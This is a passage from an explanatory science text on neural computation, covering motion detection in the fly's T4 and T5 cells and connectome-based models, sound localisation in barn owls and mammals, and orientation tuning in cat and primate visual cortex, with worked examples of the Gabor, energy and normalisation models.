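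The fly also performs the subtraction, but in its tangential cells rather than where the formula suggests. These cells collect signals from hundreds of columns. T4 and T5 cells that prefer one direction excite them, and neurons called LPi cells, which carry signals about motion in the opposite direction, inhibit them. When researchers silenced the LPi cells, the tangential cells still responded to their preferred direction, but motion the other way no longer inhibited them. They also began to respond to expanding patterns, in which opposite motions normally cancel.

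### How a T4 cell multiplies

A neuron has no obvious way to multiply two signals. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (Groschner, Malis and colleagues, 2022) found that a T4 cell approximates multiplication by combining excitation with a release from inhibition. Mi9 cells are active in the dark and keep chloride channels open in the T4 cell. These channels act as a leak, so excitation changes the cell's voltage very little. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction silences Mi9 first and then activates Mi1 and Tm3, which excite the T4 cell while the leak is smallest.

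The team's model treats the cell's voltage as an average of the voltages towards which its open channels pull it:

V = Σ g_k E_k / Σ g_k

Here g_k measures how many channels of type k are open, and E_k is the voltage they pull the cell towards. The team measured E as −71 millivolts for the channels that Mi9 controls and −21 millivolts for the excitatory channels, and fitted a permanent leak with g = 0.5 and E = −65 millivolts. The following example uses these values, ignores the inputs on the far side, and assumes that g is 1 for the Mi9 channels when open and 0.5 for the excitatory channels.

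| Mi9 channels | Excitatory channels | Calculation | Voltage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Closed | (−71 − 32.5) / 1.5 | −69 mV | 0 |
| Closed | Closed | −32.5 / 0.5 | −65 mV | 4 mV |
| Open | Open | (−71 − 10.5 − 32.5) / 2 | −57 mV | 12 mV |
| Closed | Open | (−10.5 − 32.5) / 1 | −43 mV | 26 mV |

The two changes raise the voltage by 4 and 12 millivolts separately, but by 26 millivolts together. The combined response is much larger than the sum of the separate responses, though the effect is not exact multiplication.

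If this account is correct, the cell's electrical resistance should rise just before it responds to movement in its preferred direction. Groschner and colleagues recorded from T4 cells in living flies and found that the resistance rose to about 147 per cent of its starting value. It did not rise for movement in the opposite direction or for dark edges. They then reduced the production of the chloride channel GluClα in T4 cells, which kept the resistance high. The response to an edge 60 degrees away from the preferred direction was 73 per cent of the maximum in normal cells and 90 per cent in the altered cells.

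Flies with too little GluClα in their T4 and T5 cells also turned too far in response to bright edges, but turned normally in response to dark ones. When these flies could control a dark bar on a screen, they kept it in front of them no more often than chance, while normal flies did so reliably.

This explanation does not extend easily to T5, because its slow input on the corresponding side, Tm9, is excitatory and so provides no inhibition to remove. Researchers also disagree about how much enhancement occurs in the voltage of either cell. Haag and colleagues saw enhancement in calcium signals, but electrical recordings by Gruntman and colleagues with similar flashes showed only suppression in T4. The conversion of voltage into calcium might therefore add some of the enhancement. *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* fits electrical recordings from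 both T4 and T5 with a single biophysical model.

Reverse-phi is also harder to explain with separate ON and OFF pathways, because a pattern that switches from light to dark does not activate the same pathway twice. Borst and colleagues write that lingering signals in the input cells could produce the illusion, or that ON and OFF signals could interact inside T4 and T5, as some calcium recordings suggest.

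### A network with the fly's wiring

An electron microscope can show every connection in a piece of brain, a wiring diagram called a connectome. It cannot show how strong each synapse is or how quickly each cell responds. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, investigated whether training could supply the missing values. Their model neurons follow this equation:

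τ dV_i/dt = −V_i + Σ_j α σ N f(V_j) + V_rest + e_i

V_i is the voltage of neuron i, and e_i is the light that reaches it if it is a photoreceptor. N is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, a count the team took from the connectome. The sign σ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and the team determined it mostly from data on which genes each cell type uses. The function f replaces negative values with zero. The team used training to find the time constant τ, the resting voltage V_rest and the strength of a single synapse, α.

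All cells of one type share these values, and the wiring repeats in every column, as in a convolutional network. As a result, the model has only 734 unknowns, even though it has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. A network of the same size with no restrictions on its connections would have more than two billion unknowns.

The team trained 50 versions of the fly network on clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film with a record of how each part of the image moves. A small additional network estimated that motion from the fly network's activity. It received activity from only one moment at a time and could not detect motion itself, so the fly network had to learn to do so. Unlike a digital twin, the fly network was not trained on recordings of neurons.

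Lappalainen and colleagues then compared the ten best versions with recordings from 26 studies. The typical prediction across these versions matched the ON or OFF preference of all 32 cell types for which experiments had established one. The best version got 30 right. The models also predicted that T4 cells prefer moving bright edges, that T5 cells prefer moving dark ones and that the main inputs to both have no preferred direction. In one error, the modeled Tm4 cell, an input to T5, responded to brief flashes with the wrong sign.

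Removing either the training or some of the wiring data showed what each contributes. Networks with the measured wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted ON and OFF preferences well, so these preferences come mainly from which cells excite or inhibit which others. The same networks predicted direction selectivity poorly, because it depends on timing and therefore on training. Trained networks also failed when they had data only on which cell types connect, without the signs or positions of individual connections. With those positions but no synapse counts, they could predict which cells are direction selective, but not reliably which direction each prefers.

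Even the full model did not always reach the same solution when trained. The T4 cells that should prefer upward movement did so in one group of trained networks, preferred downward movement in another, and had no preference in a third. The average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group did less than half a per cent better than the reversed one. Training on the task therefore gave only weak evidence about the mechanism. Measuring whether Mi4 or Mi9 cells prefer ON or OFF signals would add much more, because these preferences were also swapped in the networks with the reversed direction.

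Sparse connections helped because they left fewer ways to perform the task. To test this, the team built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each unit's activity from the wiring and the task alone. The typical correlation between real and reconstructed activity was 0.85 when 10 per cent of possible connections were present, but 0.38 when 80 per cent were. When the team also supplied rough estimates of connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density. Synapse counts give similar partial information about connection strengths in the fly, so sparseness is only one reason for the model's success.

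### Later connectome models

More recent models use the wiring of the whole fly brain. In *Visual Function Profiles via Multi-Path Aggregation Reveal Neuron-Level Responses*, Xie, Ren and colleagues (2025) added up the effects of many paths through about 140,000 neurons to calculate how strongly each point in the eye excites or inhibits each cell. They did not train their model on a task. Its predictions of responses to light and dark had an average correlation of 0.84 with 22 sets of measurements, compared with 0.33 for an earlier model. It reproduced the preferred directions of T4 and T5, and removing Mi1, Mi4 or Mi9 severely weakened T4's selectivity in the model. The researchers also chose how the model filters signals over time, so these results do not mean that wiring alone is enough for motion detection.

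Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, kept the fly brain's connections fixed and trained their strengths on still images. The network could distinguish colours almost perfectly, but circles from stars only 64 per cent of the time. It performed better than rewired networks with the same range of connection lengths, but worse than other random networks with the same total length of wiring and longer individual connections. The result supports the idea that the fly's wiring is efficient over short distances, but not that it is the best possible for a fixed total length.

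Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested whether such a model fails in the same way as a fly. They combined the weights of two of the earlier trained networks so that every type of T4 and T5 cell had the correct preferences, then trained a classifier to judge from the cells' activity whether an approaching object would hit the fly. An optimiser found surface textures that made the classifier mistake hits for misses. Like reverse-phi, these textures reversed the sign of the correlation between neighbouring points, as defined by the 1956 Hassenstein-Reichardt formula. An optimiser that used only this correlation, with no access to the network, also produced textures that caused errors. Researchers can now test these textures on real flies.

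Other models predict which cells detect the orientation of edges. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the shapes of the areas from which certain cells receive input to predict that three Dm3 types and three TmY types respond to edges at particular angles. Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, simulated spikes throughout the fly's brain in response to bars at different angles. In the simulation, many of the same types responded selectively to particular angles. Nearby cells in the medulla, an early part of the optic lobe, also tended to respond most strongly to similar angles, as nearby cells do in the visual cortex of cats. The maps of these angles contained pinwheels, points around which the preferred angle rotates.

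The maps call for caution, partly because nobody has yet looked for them in living flies. The team averaged the preferences of neighbouring cells, which can create smooth maps and pinwheels by itself, although the preferences also clustered before averaging. The original map left out the Dm3 and Dm15 cells. Within each of these types, most cells prefer the same angle. A later correction reports that the map remains when they are included, with a prominent band where these cells lie. Most simulated T4 and T5 cells hardly fired, even though recordings show that real ones respond to oriented bars.

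### Delay lines in the barn owl

A barn owl can catch a mouse in complete darkness by listening to it. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left, and the size of this difference indicates the sound's horizontal direction. The difference is at most a few hundred millionths of a second, much shorter than a single spike.

The American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit for measuring the difference in a sound's arrival time at the two ears in *A Place Theory of Sound Localization* (1948). Axons from the two ears run towards each other along a row of neurons, and a spike takes longer to reach neurons farther along its axon. Each neuron fires most when spikes from both ears arrive together. If a sound reaches the right ear 50 microseconds early, the spikes coincide at the neuron whose path from the right ear takes 50 microseconds longer than its path from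 the left. The position of the most active neuron therefore represents the direction of the sound.

Each neuron does much the same job as one product in the Hassenstein-Reichardt formula, with the ears as inputs A and B. The main difference is that a motion detector has one delay and signals which input came first, while the row has many different delays and signals how much earlier that input came.

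Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi described such a circuit in the owl's brainstem in *A Circuit for Detection of Interaural Time Differences in the Brain Stem of the Barn Owl* (1990). Axons from the two ears enter the nucleus laminaris from opposite sides. The researchers recorded spikes at different depths and found that their delay grew steadily along the axons, by about 160 microseconds over 0.7 millimetres. This matches the range of time differences the owl hears. The axons conduct slowly for their type, at 3 to 5 metres per second, which allows such delays over a short distance. Neurons in the nucleus fired most when the difference in the sound's arrival time at the two ears offset the difference between the axons' delays.

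The spikes follow individual cycles of the sound, so the time difference between the ears is ambiguous. A 5-kilohertz tone repeats every 200 microseconds, so a neuron that responds best to a difference of +50 microseconds responds equally well to −150. At 4 kilohertz the cycle lasts 250 microseconds, and the alternative is −200. Only +50 fits both tones, so later neurons that combine several frequencies can find the true direction. Owls also use differences in loudness between their asymmetrical ears to judge a sound's height. Peña and Konishi found that some neurons in the midbrain combine timing and loudness by something close to multiplication, and *Multiplicative processing in the modeling of cognitive activities in large neural networks* lists their work among the evidence that real neurons multiply.

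### A different comparison in mammals

Jeffress's theory predicts that an animal's neurons are tuned to time differences between the ears that are spread across the range its head can produce. David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer tested this in guinea pigs in *A Neural Code for Low-Frequency Sound Localization in Mammals* (2001). Many neurons were tuned to differences too large for a guinea pig's head to produce, and neurons that responded best to lower frequencies were tuned to larger differences. Most neurons on each side of the brain responded best to sounds that reached the opposite ear first.

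A simple tuning curve shows why such neurons could still be useful. Suppose that a neuron's firing rate, as a share of its maximum, is

r = ½[1 + cos 2πf(d − d₀)]

where f is the sound's frequency, d is the time difference and d₀ is the preferred difference. For a 500-hertz tone and a neuron that prefers zero, moving the sound from d = 0 to d = 50 microseconds lowers the rate by less than 1 per cent of the maximum. If the neuron instead prefers 250 microseconds, or an eighth of a cycle, the same movement raises its rate from 85 to 90 per cent. The steep side of the curve is therefore more informative than the peak. At the owl's 5 kilohertz, by contrast, a neuron that prefers zero loses half its response over the same 50 microseconds, so peaks work well.

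A mammal could locate a low-frequency sound by comparing the total activity of these broadly tuned populations on the two sides of the brain. The mammal would not need a neuron for each direction, and a change in loudness that affected both populations equally would barely alter the comparison.

The delays also seem to arise differently than in the owl. In *Precise Inhibition Is Essential for Microsecond Interaural Time Difference Coding* (2002), Antje Brand and colleagues recorded from the gerbil's brainstem and blocked the inhibitory transmitter glycine. The neurons' preferred time differences moved towards zero, which suggests that well-timed inhibition had shifted them away from it. However, *In Vivo Coincidence Detection in Mammalian Sound Localization Generates Phase Delays* (2015), by Tom Franken and colleagues, attributes the shifts to the neurons' own electrical properties.

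The evidence from small mammals may not apply to all mammals at all frequencies. In *Optimal Neural Population Coding of an Auditory Spatial Cue* (2004), Nicol Harper and McAlpine calculated that two broad populations work best for small heads and low frequencies, while a spread of preferred differences like the owl's works better for larger heads or higher frequencies. For humans, they predicted two broad populations only below about 400 hertz.

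## How visual cortex detects edges: simple and complex cells

The fly's T4 and T5 cells prefer one direction of movement although none of their main inputs does. In cats and monkeys, selectivity for orientation, the angle of an edge or bar, similarly arises in the cortex. Neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to V1, have round centre-surround receptive fields and respond about equally to bars at any angle. Many V1 neurons respond only to a narrow range of angles. Around 1960, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two types of these neurons, simple and complex cells, and proposed how the cortex could build complex cells from simple ones. Designers of artificial networks later borrowed the scheme, but physiologists still disagree about how much of V1 it explains.

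### Slits, edges and bars

For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from several hundred V1 neurons in 24 lightly anaesthetised cats and studied 45 of them for two to nine hours each. They began with small spots of light, as Kuffler had in the retina. In one cell, a spot 1 degree wide at the centre of the receptive field produced weak firing, and a spot 8 degrees wide, which covered the whole field, produced none. A vertical slit of light 1 degree wide and 8 degrees long made the cell fire strongly. A horizontal slit through the same point had no effect.

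Mapping the receptive field showed why the cell responded differently to vertical and horizontal slits of light. Light falling on a narrow vertical strip excited the cell, and light on either side of the strip inhibited it. The vertical slit covered the strip and missed its flanks, while the horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and more of the flanks.

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, examined 303 cells in 40 cats. They anaesthetised the animals, paralysed them to keep their eyes still, and projected patterns of white light onto a screen 1.5 metres away. They classified 233 of the cells as simple and 70 as complex.

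A simple cell's receptive field had separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light added up within each region, excitatory and inhibitory regions opposed each other, and a map made with small spots of light roughly predicted the response to other shapes. Geniculate cells also had these properties, but in simple cells the regions lay side by side with straight boundaries between them. Rotating the most effective slit of light by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly reduced or abolished the response. The response was also very sensitive to the slit's position.

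Complex cells were as sensitive to rotation as simple cells but much less sensitive to position. Small spots either had no effect on them or produced mixed on-off responses throughout the field, so Hubel and Wiesel had to find the best stimulus by trial and error. One cell fired when a vertical edge with its bright side on the left appeared anywhere in its 16-degree-long field. Another responded to a narrow horizontal slit at any height within its 3-degree field, but its response fell rapidly as the slit grew wider, even though a wider slit let in more light. Of the 70 complex cells, 50 responded best to slits, 14 to edges and 6 to dark bars.

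The proportions of simple and complex cells are less certain than their descriptions. To save time, Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and they acknowledged that some of these might have turned out to be complex on closer study. Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) report in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* that physiologists who follow the same definitions generally find about equal numbers of the two types.

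About 84 per cent of the cells in the 1962 study received signals from both eyes and responded best to the same orientation through each. Hubel and Wiesel later disrupted this arrangement by closing one eye of young kittens.

### Building a simple cell, then a complex one

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each simple cell receives excitation from a group of geniculate cells whose receptive fields lie along a line. If these are on-centre cells, a slit of light along the line covers all their centres and excites them together. Their surrounds form the simple cell's inhibitory flanks, and off-centre cells on either side of the line might strengthen these flanks.

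A three-by-three filter with [−1, 2, −1] in every row is a minimal version of the resulting receptive field. In the table, each lit point has a brightness of 1, and the simple cell's output is the weighted sum of the brightnesses, or zero if that sum is negative.

| Light on the patch | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar, middle column | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 6 |
| Horizontal bar, any row | −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
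| Diagonal bar, corner to corner | −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Uniform light | 6 − 6 = 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge, middle and right columns lit | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Vertical bar, left column | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |

In the last row, the bar is still vertical, but moving it by one column eliminates the response. A later cell that received only this output could not distinguish a shifted vertical bar from a horizontal one.

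Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives excitation from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at slightly different positions. For example, in a patch five columns wide, the simple cells could be copies of the same filter centred on columns 2, 3 and 4.

| Light on the patch | Copy at column 2 | Copy at column 3 | Copy at column 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar, column 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
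| Vertical bar, column 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Vertical bar, column 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Horizontal bar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five columns lit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total stays the same wherever the vertical bar falls, and it is zero for a horizontal bar or a slit that fills the patch. The real cell also stopped responding to wide slits. The simple cells must replace negative values with zero before the complex cell adds up their outputs. Otherwise a bar in column 3 would give −3 + 6 − 3 = 0, and the complex cell would not respond.

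The arrangement of cells in the cortex made this wiring plausible. An electrode moving straight down from the surface passed through a column of cells that all preferred the same orientation but had receptive fields in slightly different positions. These are the inputs a complex cell would need. However, Hubel and Wiesel had no direct evidence for either set of connections and warned readers not to take their diagrams literally.

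Hubel and Wiesel also noticed that selectivity increases at each stage from the retina to the simple cell but decreases at the complex cell, which responds to stimuli that its individual inputs do not. They suggested that a still later cell could combine the outputs of several complex cells and so recognise a whole shape even if its position and size varied somewhat.

### The Gabor function and the energy model

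Real simple-cell fields fade out gradually and can have several stripes. The standard description is the Gabor function, a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped curve:

G(x, y) = exp[−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²] cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

Here x′ is the distance across the stripes and y′ the distance along them. The angle θ sets the orientation, λ is the combined width of a light and a dark stripe, σ sets the size of the field, and γ sets its length relative to its width. The phase φ shifts the stripes within the field. With φ = 0, a bright strip lies between two darker ones, so the filter detects bars, like the rows of [−1, 2, −1]. With φ = 90 degrees, a bright region lies beside a dark one, so the filter detects edges, like the rows of [1, 0, −1].

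In an example from Carandini and colleagues, a Gabor function fitted by eye to the receptive field of a ferret simple cell predicted the cell's responses to 500 photographs with a correlation of 0.73, but this was the most predictable cell in the experiment. In general, the map of a simple cell's receptive field accurately predicts its preferred orientation and stripe width but overestimates how broadly the cell is tuned.

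For complex cells, the standard description is the energy model, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen set out in 1985. It uses two Gabor filters that differ only in phase, by a quarter of a cycle:

E = (g₁·x)² + (g₂·x)²

The two products are the weighted sums that the filters g₁ and g₂ give for the image x. Suppose the image is a grating, a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes, at the filters' preferred angle and width. As the grating moves, the filter outputs are close to A cos p and A sin p, where p is its position within the cycle and A depends on the contrast between the light and dark stripes. Since cos²p + sin²p = 1, the energy is always A². When the stripes line up with g₁, the outputs are A and 0. An eighth of a cycle later, both are about 0.71A, and their squares still add up to A².

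The energy model also responds equally to a pattern and its photographic negative, because squaring removes the sign. Two simple cells of opposite polarity can together produce the squared output of one filter, with one squaring the positive values and the other the negative ones. The model is therefore a compact version of Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, with four simple cells a quarter-cycle apart feeding one complex cell.

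A related model, with two filters estimated from each cell's responses, predicted the preferred orientations of complex cells in cats with an average error of 3.6 degrees. However, its predictions for random bars and natural images fell far short of the best possible accuracy in most cells. A model can therefore describe a neuron's tuning well and still fail to predict most of its responses.

### Evidence for aligned inputs

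Physiologists took about 25 years to test the first stage of the wiring directly, because they had to record simultaneously from a geniculate cell and a simple cell that it excites. *Mechanisms of Orientation Selectivity in the Primary Visual Cortex* (Priebe, 2016) reviews the experiments. Two groups, one led by Keiji Tanaka and the other by Clay Reid and Jose-Manuel Alonso, found that the receptive fields of connected cells matched in position and polarity. For instance, the centre of an on-centre geniculate cell's field lay in a region where light excited the simple cell.

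Such pairs do not show that the inputs to one cell form a line. Barbara Chapman and colleagues silenced the cortex with the drug muscimol and recorded from the geniculate axons that still fired within a single orientation column. Together, the axons' receptive fields formed an elongated region at the column's preferred angle.

David Ferster's group then tested whether this input alone could produce orientation tuning. They cooled the cortex to stop its cells from exciting one another and measured the voltage inside individual neurons. The neurons still responded to signals from the thalamus, which contains the geniculate nucleus, and their orientation tuning was largely unchanged. The group later obtained a similar result by silencing the cortex with an electric shock. In mice, Anthony Lien and Massimo Scanziani used light to activate inhibitory neurons that suppressed the rest of the cortex,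 and the remaining thalamic input was still selective for orientation.

Silencing the cortex shows that the combined thalamic input is tuned, but the tuning could also come from the geniculate cells themselves. *Subcortical orientation biases explain orientation selectivity of visual cortical cells* cites mild orientation preferences in the retina or geniculate nucleus of every species examined, and proposes that broad inhibition in the cortex strengthens them. The two explanations are compatible, because slightly elongated fields in a row would produce stronger tuning than round ones. In mice, many geniculate cells are clearly selective for orientation or direction, and Priebe considers their contribution to cortical tuning unresolved. For cats, Chapman's and Ferster's results together are strong evidence that thalamic input sets a simple cell's preferred orientation.

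### Why tuning should broaden with contrast

A simple cell fires more when contrast increases, but the range of edge angles that excites it stays about the same. The first stage of Hubel and Wiesel's model does not predict this.

An example with three on-centre cells, one above another, shows why. Each has the nine-point filter used earlier for the retina, with +8 in the middle and −1 at each neighbour. A vertical bar one point wide through all three centres gives each cell 8 − 2 = 6, for a total of 18. A horizontal bar can cross only one centre at a time, so one cell contributes 6 and the others contribute nothing, because their weighted sums are negative. If the simple cell fires only when its total input exceeds 10, it responds to the vertical bar alone. Doubling the contrast raises the totals to 36 and 12, and the cell now responds to both bars. A threshold of 15 would exclude the horizontal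 bar at both contrasts, but the cell would respond to both bars again at three times the original contrast.

Physiologists call this the iceberg effect, because more of the tuning curve rises above the threshold as the input grows. For many years, the favoured solution was inhibition from cortical cells that prefer other angles. If this inhibition cancelled the excitation from non-preferred angles, a grating at right angles to the preferred one should leave the simple cell's voltage unchanged or lower it. Ian Finn and colleagues measured the voltage in 120 simple cells and found that such a grating raised it, on average by 43 per cent as much as the preferred grating did. The rise was larger in cells that received more of their excitation directly from the thalamus.

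Their alternative explanation relies on noise. A cell's voltage fluctuates from moment to moment, and it fluctuates more when contrast is low. Suppose a cell fires whenever its voltage is at least 10 millivolts above rest. A faint grating at the preferred angle raises the voltage by 5 millivolts on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A strong grating at right angles to the preferred angle raises it by 6 millivolts, with a standard deviation of 2. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the cell is above threshold about 11 per cent of the time for the faint grating and 2 per cent for the strong one. The preferred grating therefore produces more spikes even though it raises the voltage less on average.

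Recordings from groups of neighbouring geniculate cells suggest that this change in variability comes from the thalamus. If so, the cortex need not add inhibition to keep tuning constant. Priebe, who co-authored some of the studies, favours this account but notes that inhibition could still affect the variability. Most of the evidence comes from cats. *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* points out that the studies establishing constant tuning width used carnivores or squirrels, and attributes part of the effect in primates to the cells' adaptation to contrast.

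### Inhibition and recurrent connections

Some evidence suggests that inhibition shapes orientation tuning. Drugs that block the inhibitory transmitter GABA broaden the tuning. Many simple cells also have a push-pull arrangement, in which a bright spot excites the cell and a dark spot at the same place inhibits it, or the reverse.

In 1998, Todd Troyer and colleagues proposed that push-pull inhibition also removes the part of the thalamic input that does not depend on orientation. In the example with three geniculate cells, the horizontal bar's input is 6 at the lower contrast and 12 at the higher. Inhibition of the same size would leave nothing for the horizontal bar and 12 and 24, respectively, for the vertical one, so tuning would no longer broaden at higher contrast. Finn's recordings show that real inhibition does not cancel all of this input, but it could cancel some.

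Recurrent models give the cortex a larger role. V1 neurons with similar preferred angles excite one another while broader inhibition suppresses the rest, so the network can turn a weak preference in the thalamic input into sharp tuning. Anatomy makes these models attractive. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, cites estimates that the geniculate nucleus provides less than 5 per cent of the excitatory input to layer 4, where most of its axons end, and accounts for less than 35 per cent of a V1 neuron's response.

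However, a small input can still determine what a cell prefers if the cortex mainly amplifies it. Ferster's cooling experiments fit this interpretation, since orientation tuning survived the loss of most cortical activity. *Comparison Among Some Models of Orientation Selectivity* (2006) found that when recurrent connections were strong enough to produce typical tuning, simulated cells lost information about the position of the stripes, which a simple cell must have. A feedforward model with push-pull inhibition kept this information and produced sharp tuning.

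The surrounding cortex does affect tuning in real animals. Neurons whose neighbours share their preferred angle are more sharply tuned than neurons near pinwheels. The spike threshold also sharpens tuning, which can be three or more times narrower in a cell's firing than in its voltage. Thalamic input therefore seems to set the preferred angle, while the threshold and nearby neurons influence how sharply the cell is tuned. The dispute matters outside vision because cortical circuits are similar from area to area. If V1 relies on inhibition between neighbouring cells, other areas probably do too (Priebe and Ferster, 2008).

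### Divisive normalisation

A simple cell responds less to its preferred grating when a second grating, the mask, crosses it at right angles, even if the mask alone produces no spikes. This cross-orientation suppression can halve the response to a strong preferred grating and almost abolish the response to a weak one. A weighted sum followed by a threshold cannot explain this suppression, because a mask that adds nothing to the sum should not affect the response.

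In 1992, the neuroscientist David Heeger proposed that each cell's response is divided by the activity of a pool of cells with overlapping fields. In a common form, the equation is

R_i = k D_i² / (σ² + Σ_j w_j D_j²)

D_i is the cell's own weighted sum, with negative values replaced by zero, and k sets its maximum response. The sum in the denominator adds the squared drives of the cells in the pool, each weighted by w_j. The constant σ prevents division by zero and determines how much contrast the cell needs before its response begins to level off.

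In this example, k is 100, σ is 10, and a grating's drive equals its contrast in per cent. The pool contains cells tuned to every orientation, so a grating at any angle adds its squared contrast to the denominator. Only the preferred grating contributes to the numerator.

| Preferred grating | Mask | Calculation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 100 × 100 / (100 + 100) | 50 |
| 10% | 40% | 100 × 100 / (100 + 100 + 1,600) | 6 |
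| 40% | None | 100 × 1,600 / (100 + 1,600) | 94 |
| 40% | 40% | 100 × 1,600 / (100 + 1,600 + 1,600) | 48 |

The strong mask removes most of the response to the weak grating and about half the response to the strong grating. The model also reproduces saturation, since quadrupling the contrast less than doubles the response.

Normalisation also keeps tuning width constant. If a grating slightly off the preferred angle provides 60 per cent of the preferred drive, it produces 0.6² = 36 per cent of the preferred response at any contrast, because the denominator is the same for both angles. In the example, that is 18 instead of 50 at 10 per cent contrast, and 34 instead of 94 at 40 per cent. Normalisation only preserves this selectivity, which the filter has already created by making D_i depend on orientation.

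Heeger's original circuit used inhibition from other cortical neurons, but several features of cross-orientation suppression suggest a different source. A mask shown to one eye has little effect on the response to a grating shown to the other, although most cortical cells receive signals from both eyes. Masks that flicker too fast for most cortical cells to follow still suppress the response. The suppression also begins as soon as the response does, which leaves no time for an inhibitory circuit to act.

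Geniculate cells could produce much of the suppression that occurs when two gratings cross. Their firing levels off at high contrast and cannot fall below zero. When the gratings cross, some geniculate cells receive twice the contrast but respond only slightly more, while others stop responding because they lie where light and dark stripes cancel. Priebe reports that a model with these two properties predicts a 15 per cent drop in the fluctuating part of the thalamic input for strong gratings and 50 per cent for weak ones, close to the drop in simple cells' voltage. The spike threshold then makes the suppression larger. The model also predicts a rise in average voltage that recordings do not show, so it is incomplete.

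The normalisation equation can remain useful even if the proposed mechanism changes. Carandini and colleagues find it ironic that supporters of normalisation came to prefer a different physiological explanation while keeping roughly the same equation. *A recurrent circuit implements normalization, simulating the dynamics of V1 activity* (Heeger and Zemlianova, 2020) returned to cortical connections with a circuit in which neurons influence one another through feedback.

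### The line between simple and complex cells

Physiologists now often classify V1 cells by their response to a moving grating. A simple cell fires in bursts as the stripes pass over its excitatory region, while a complex cell fires more steadily. The modulation ratio, F₁/F₀, is how much firing rises and falls at the frequency of the passing stripes, divided by the average increase in firing. Cells with ratios above 1 are nearly always simple by the older criteria, and those with ratios below 1 are nearly always complex. In cats, the ratios form two clusters.

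The spike threshold can create such clusters from cells whose properties vary continuously. For example, three cells might each have a voltage that swings 4 millivolts above and below its average as a grating moves, and a firing rate proportional to how far its voltage exceeds a threshold of 6 millivolts.

| Average voltage above rest | Modulation ratio of voltage | Modulation ratio of firing |
|---|---|---|
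| 14 mV | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 10 mV | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 6 mV | 0.67 | 1.57 |

The cells' voltages differ only moderately, but by firing rate one is clearly complex and another clearly simple. Priebe and colleagues concluded from recordings in 2004 that the two types differ in degree. Some cells with simple properties also have partly overlapping excitatory and inhibitory regions, and Carandini and colleagues suggest that many complex cells may differ from simple ones only in the strength of inhibition.

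The distinction has some anatomical support in cats, where simple cells are more common in the layer that receives thalamic input and complex cells are more common in the layers above. In mice, both types are spread evenly across the layers. Olshausen asks whether the categories are real or a result of testing neurons with bars of light. Even if simple and complex cells are not separate types, selectivity for a pattern and pooling over positions are different operations, and a cell could combine them in any proportion.

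### How much of V1 the models explain

By 2005, the standard model of a V1 neuron combined linear filters, squaring and normalisation. That year, Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that as much as 85 per cent of V1's function was still unexplained. They based this estimate on the share of neurons that experiments had properly sampled and the share of those neurons' responses that models could predict.

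Sampling was a problem because electrodes tend to pick up neurons that fire often. The brain's energy supply suggests that the average cortical neuron in primates fires less than once per second, yet many studies reported much higher rates even without a stimulus. Olshausen estimated that experimenters had missed 50 to 60 per cent of neurons because they fired rarely, and others because their spikes were small or they did not respond to the chosen stimuli. That left about 40 per cent. For the recorded neurons, Carandini and colleagues report that models predicted about 40 per cent of the explainable (non-random) variance in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two figures gives 16 per cent.

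This calculation counts every unsampled neuron as wholly unexplained, so it measures missing evidence as well as known failures of the models. The 40 per cent figure for prediction is firmer, because it comes from testing models on data not used to fit them. One cause of the poor predictions is that filters covering only the central receptive field cannot predict the effects of surrounding stimuli. James Knierim and David Van Essen found that, across 122 V1 cells, a surrounding texture reduced the response to a bar by 34 per cent on average.

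Network models have since improved the predictions, partly by replacing Gabor filters. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compared networks that began with Gabor filters to networks that began with a more varied set of complex shapes. The varied filters predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons much better, especially for neurons that earlier tests had shown to respond most strongly to complex patterns. Part of the standard model's error was therefore due to neurons' selectivity for patterns other than straight edges and bars.

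Convolutional networks fitted to recordings from monkey V1 also outperform the classical models. Their later layers are hard to interpret, so some researchers replace them with divisive normalisation. In mice, researchers have used network models to find neurons with two-part receptive fields and neurons that signal two different features.

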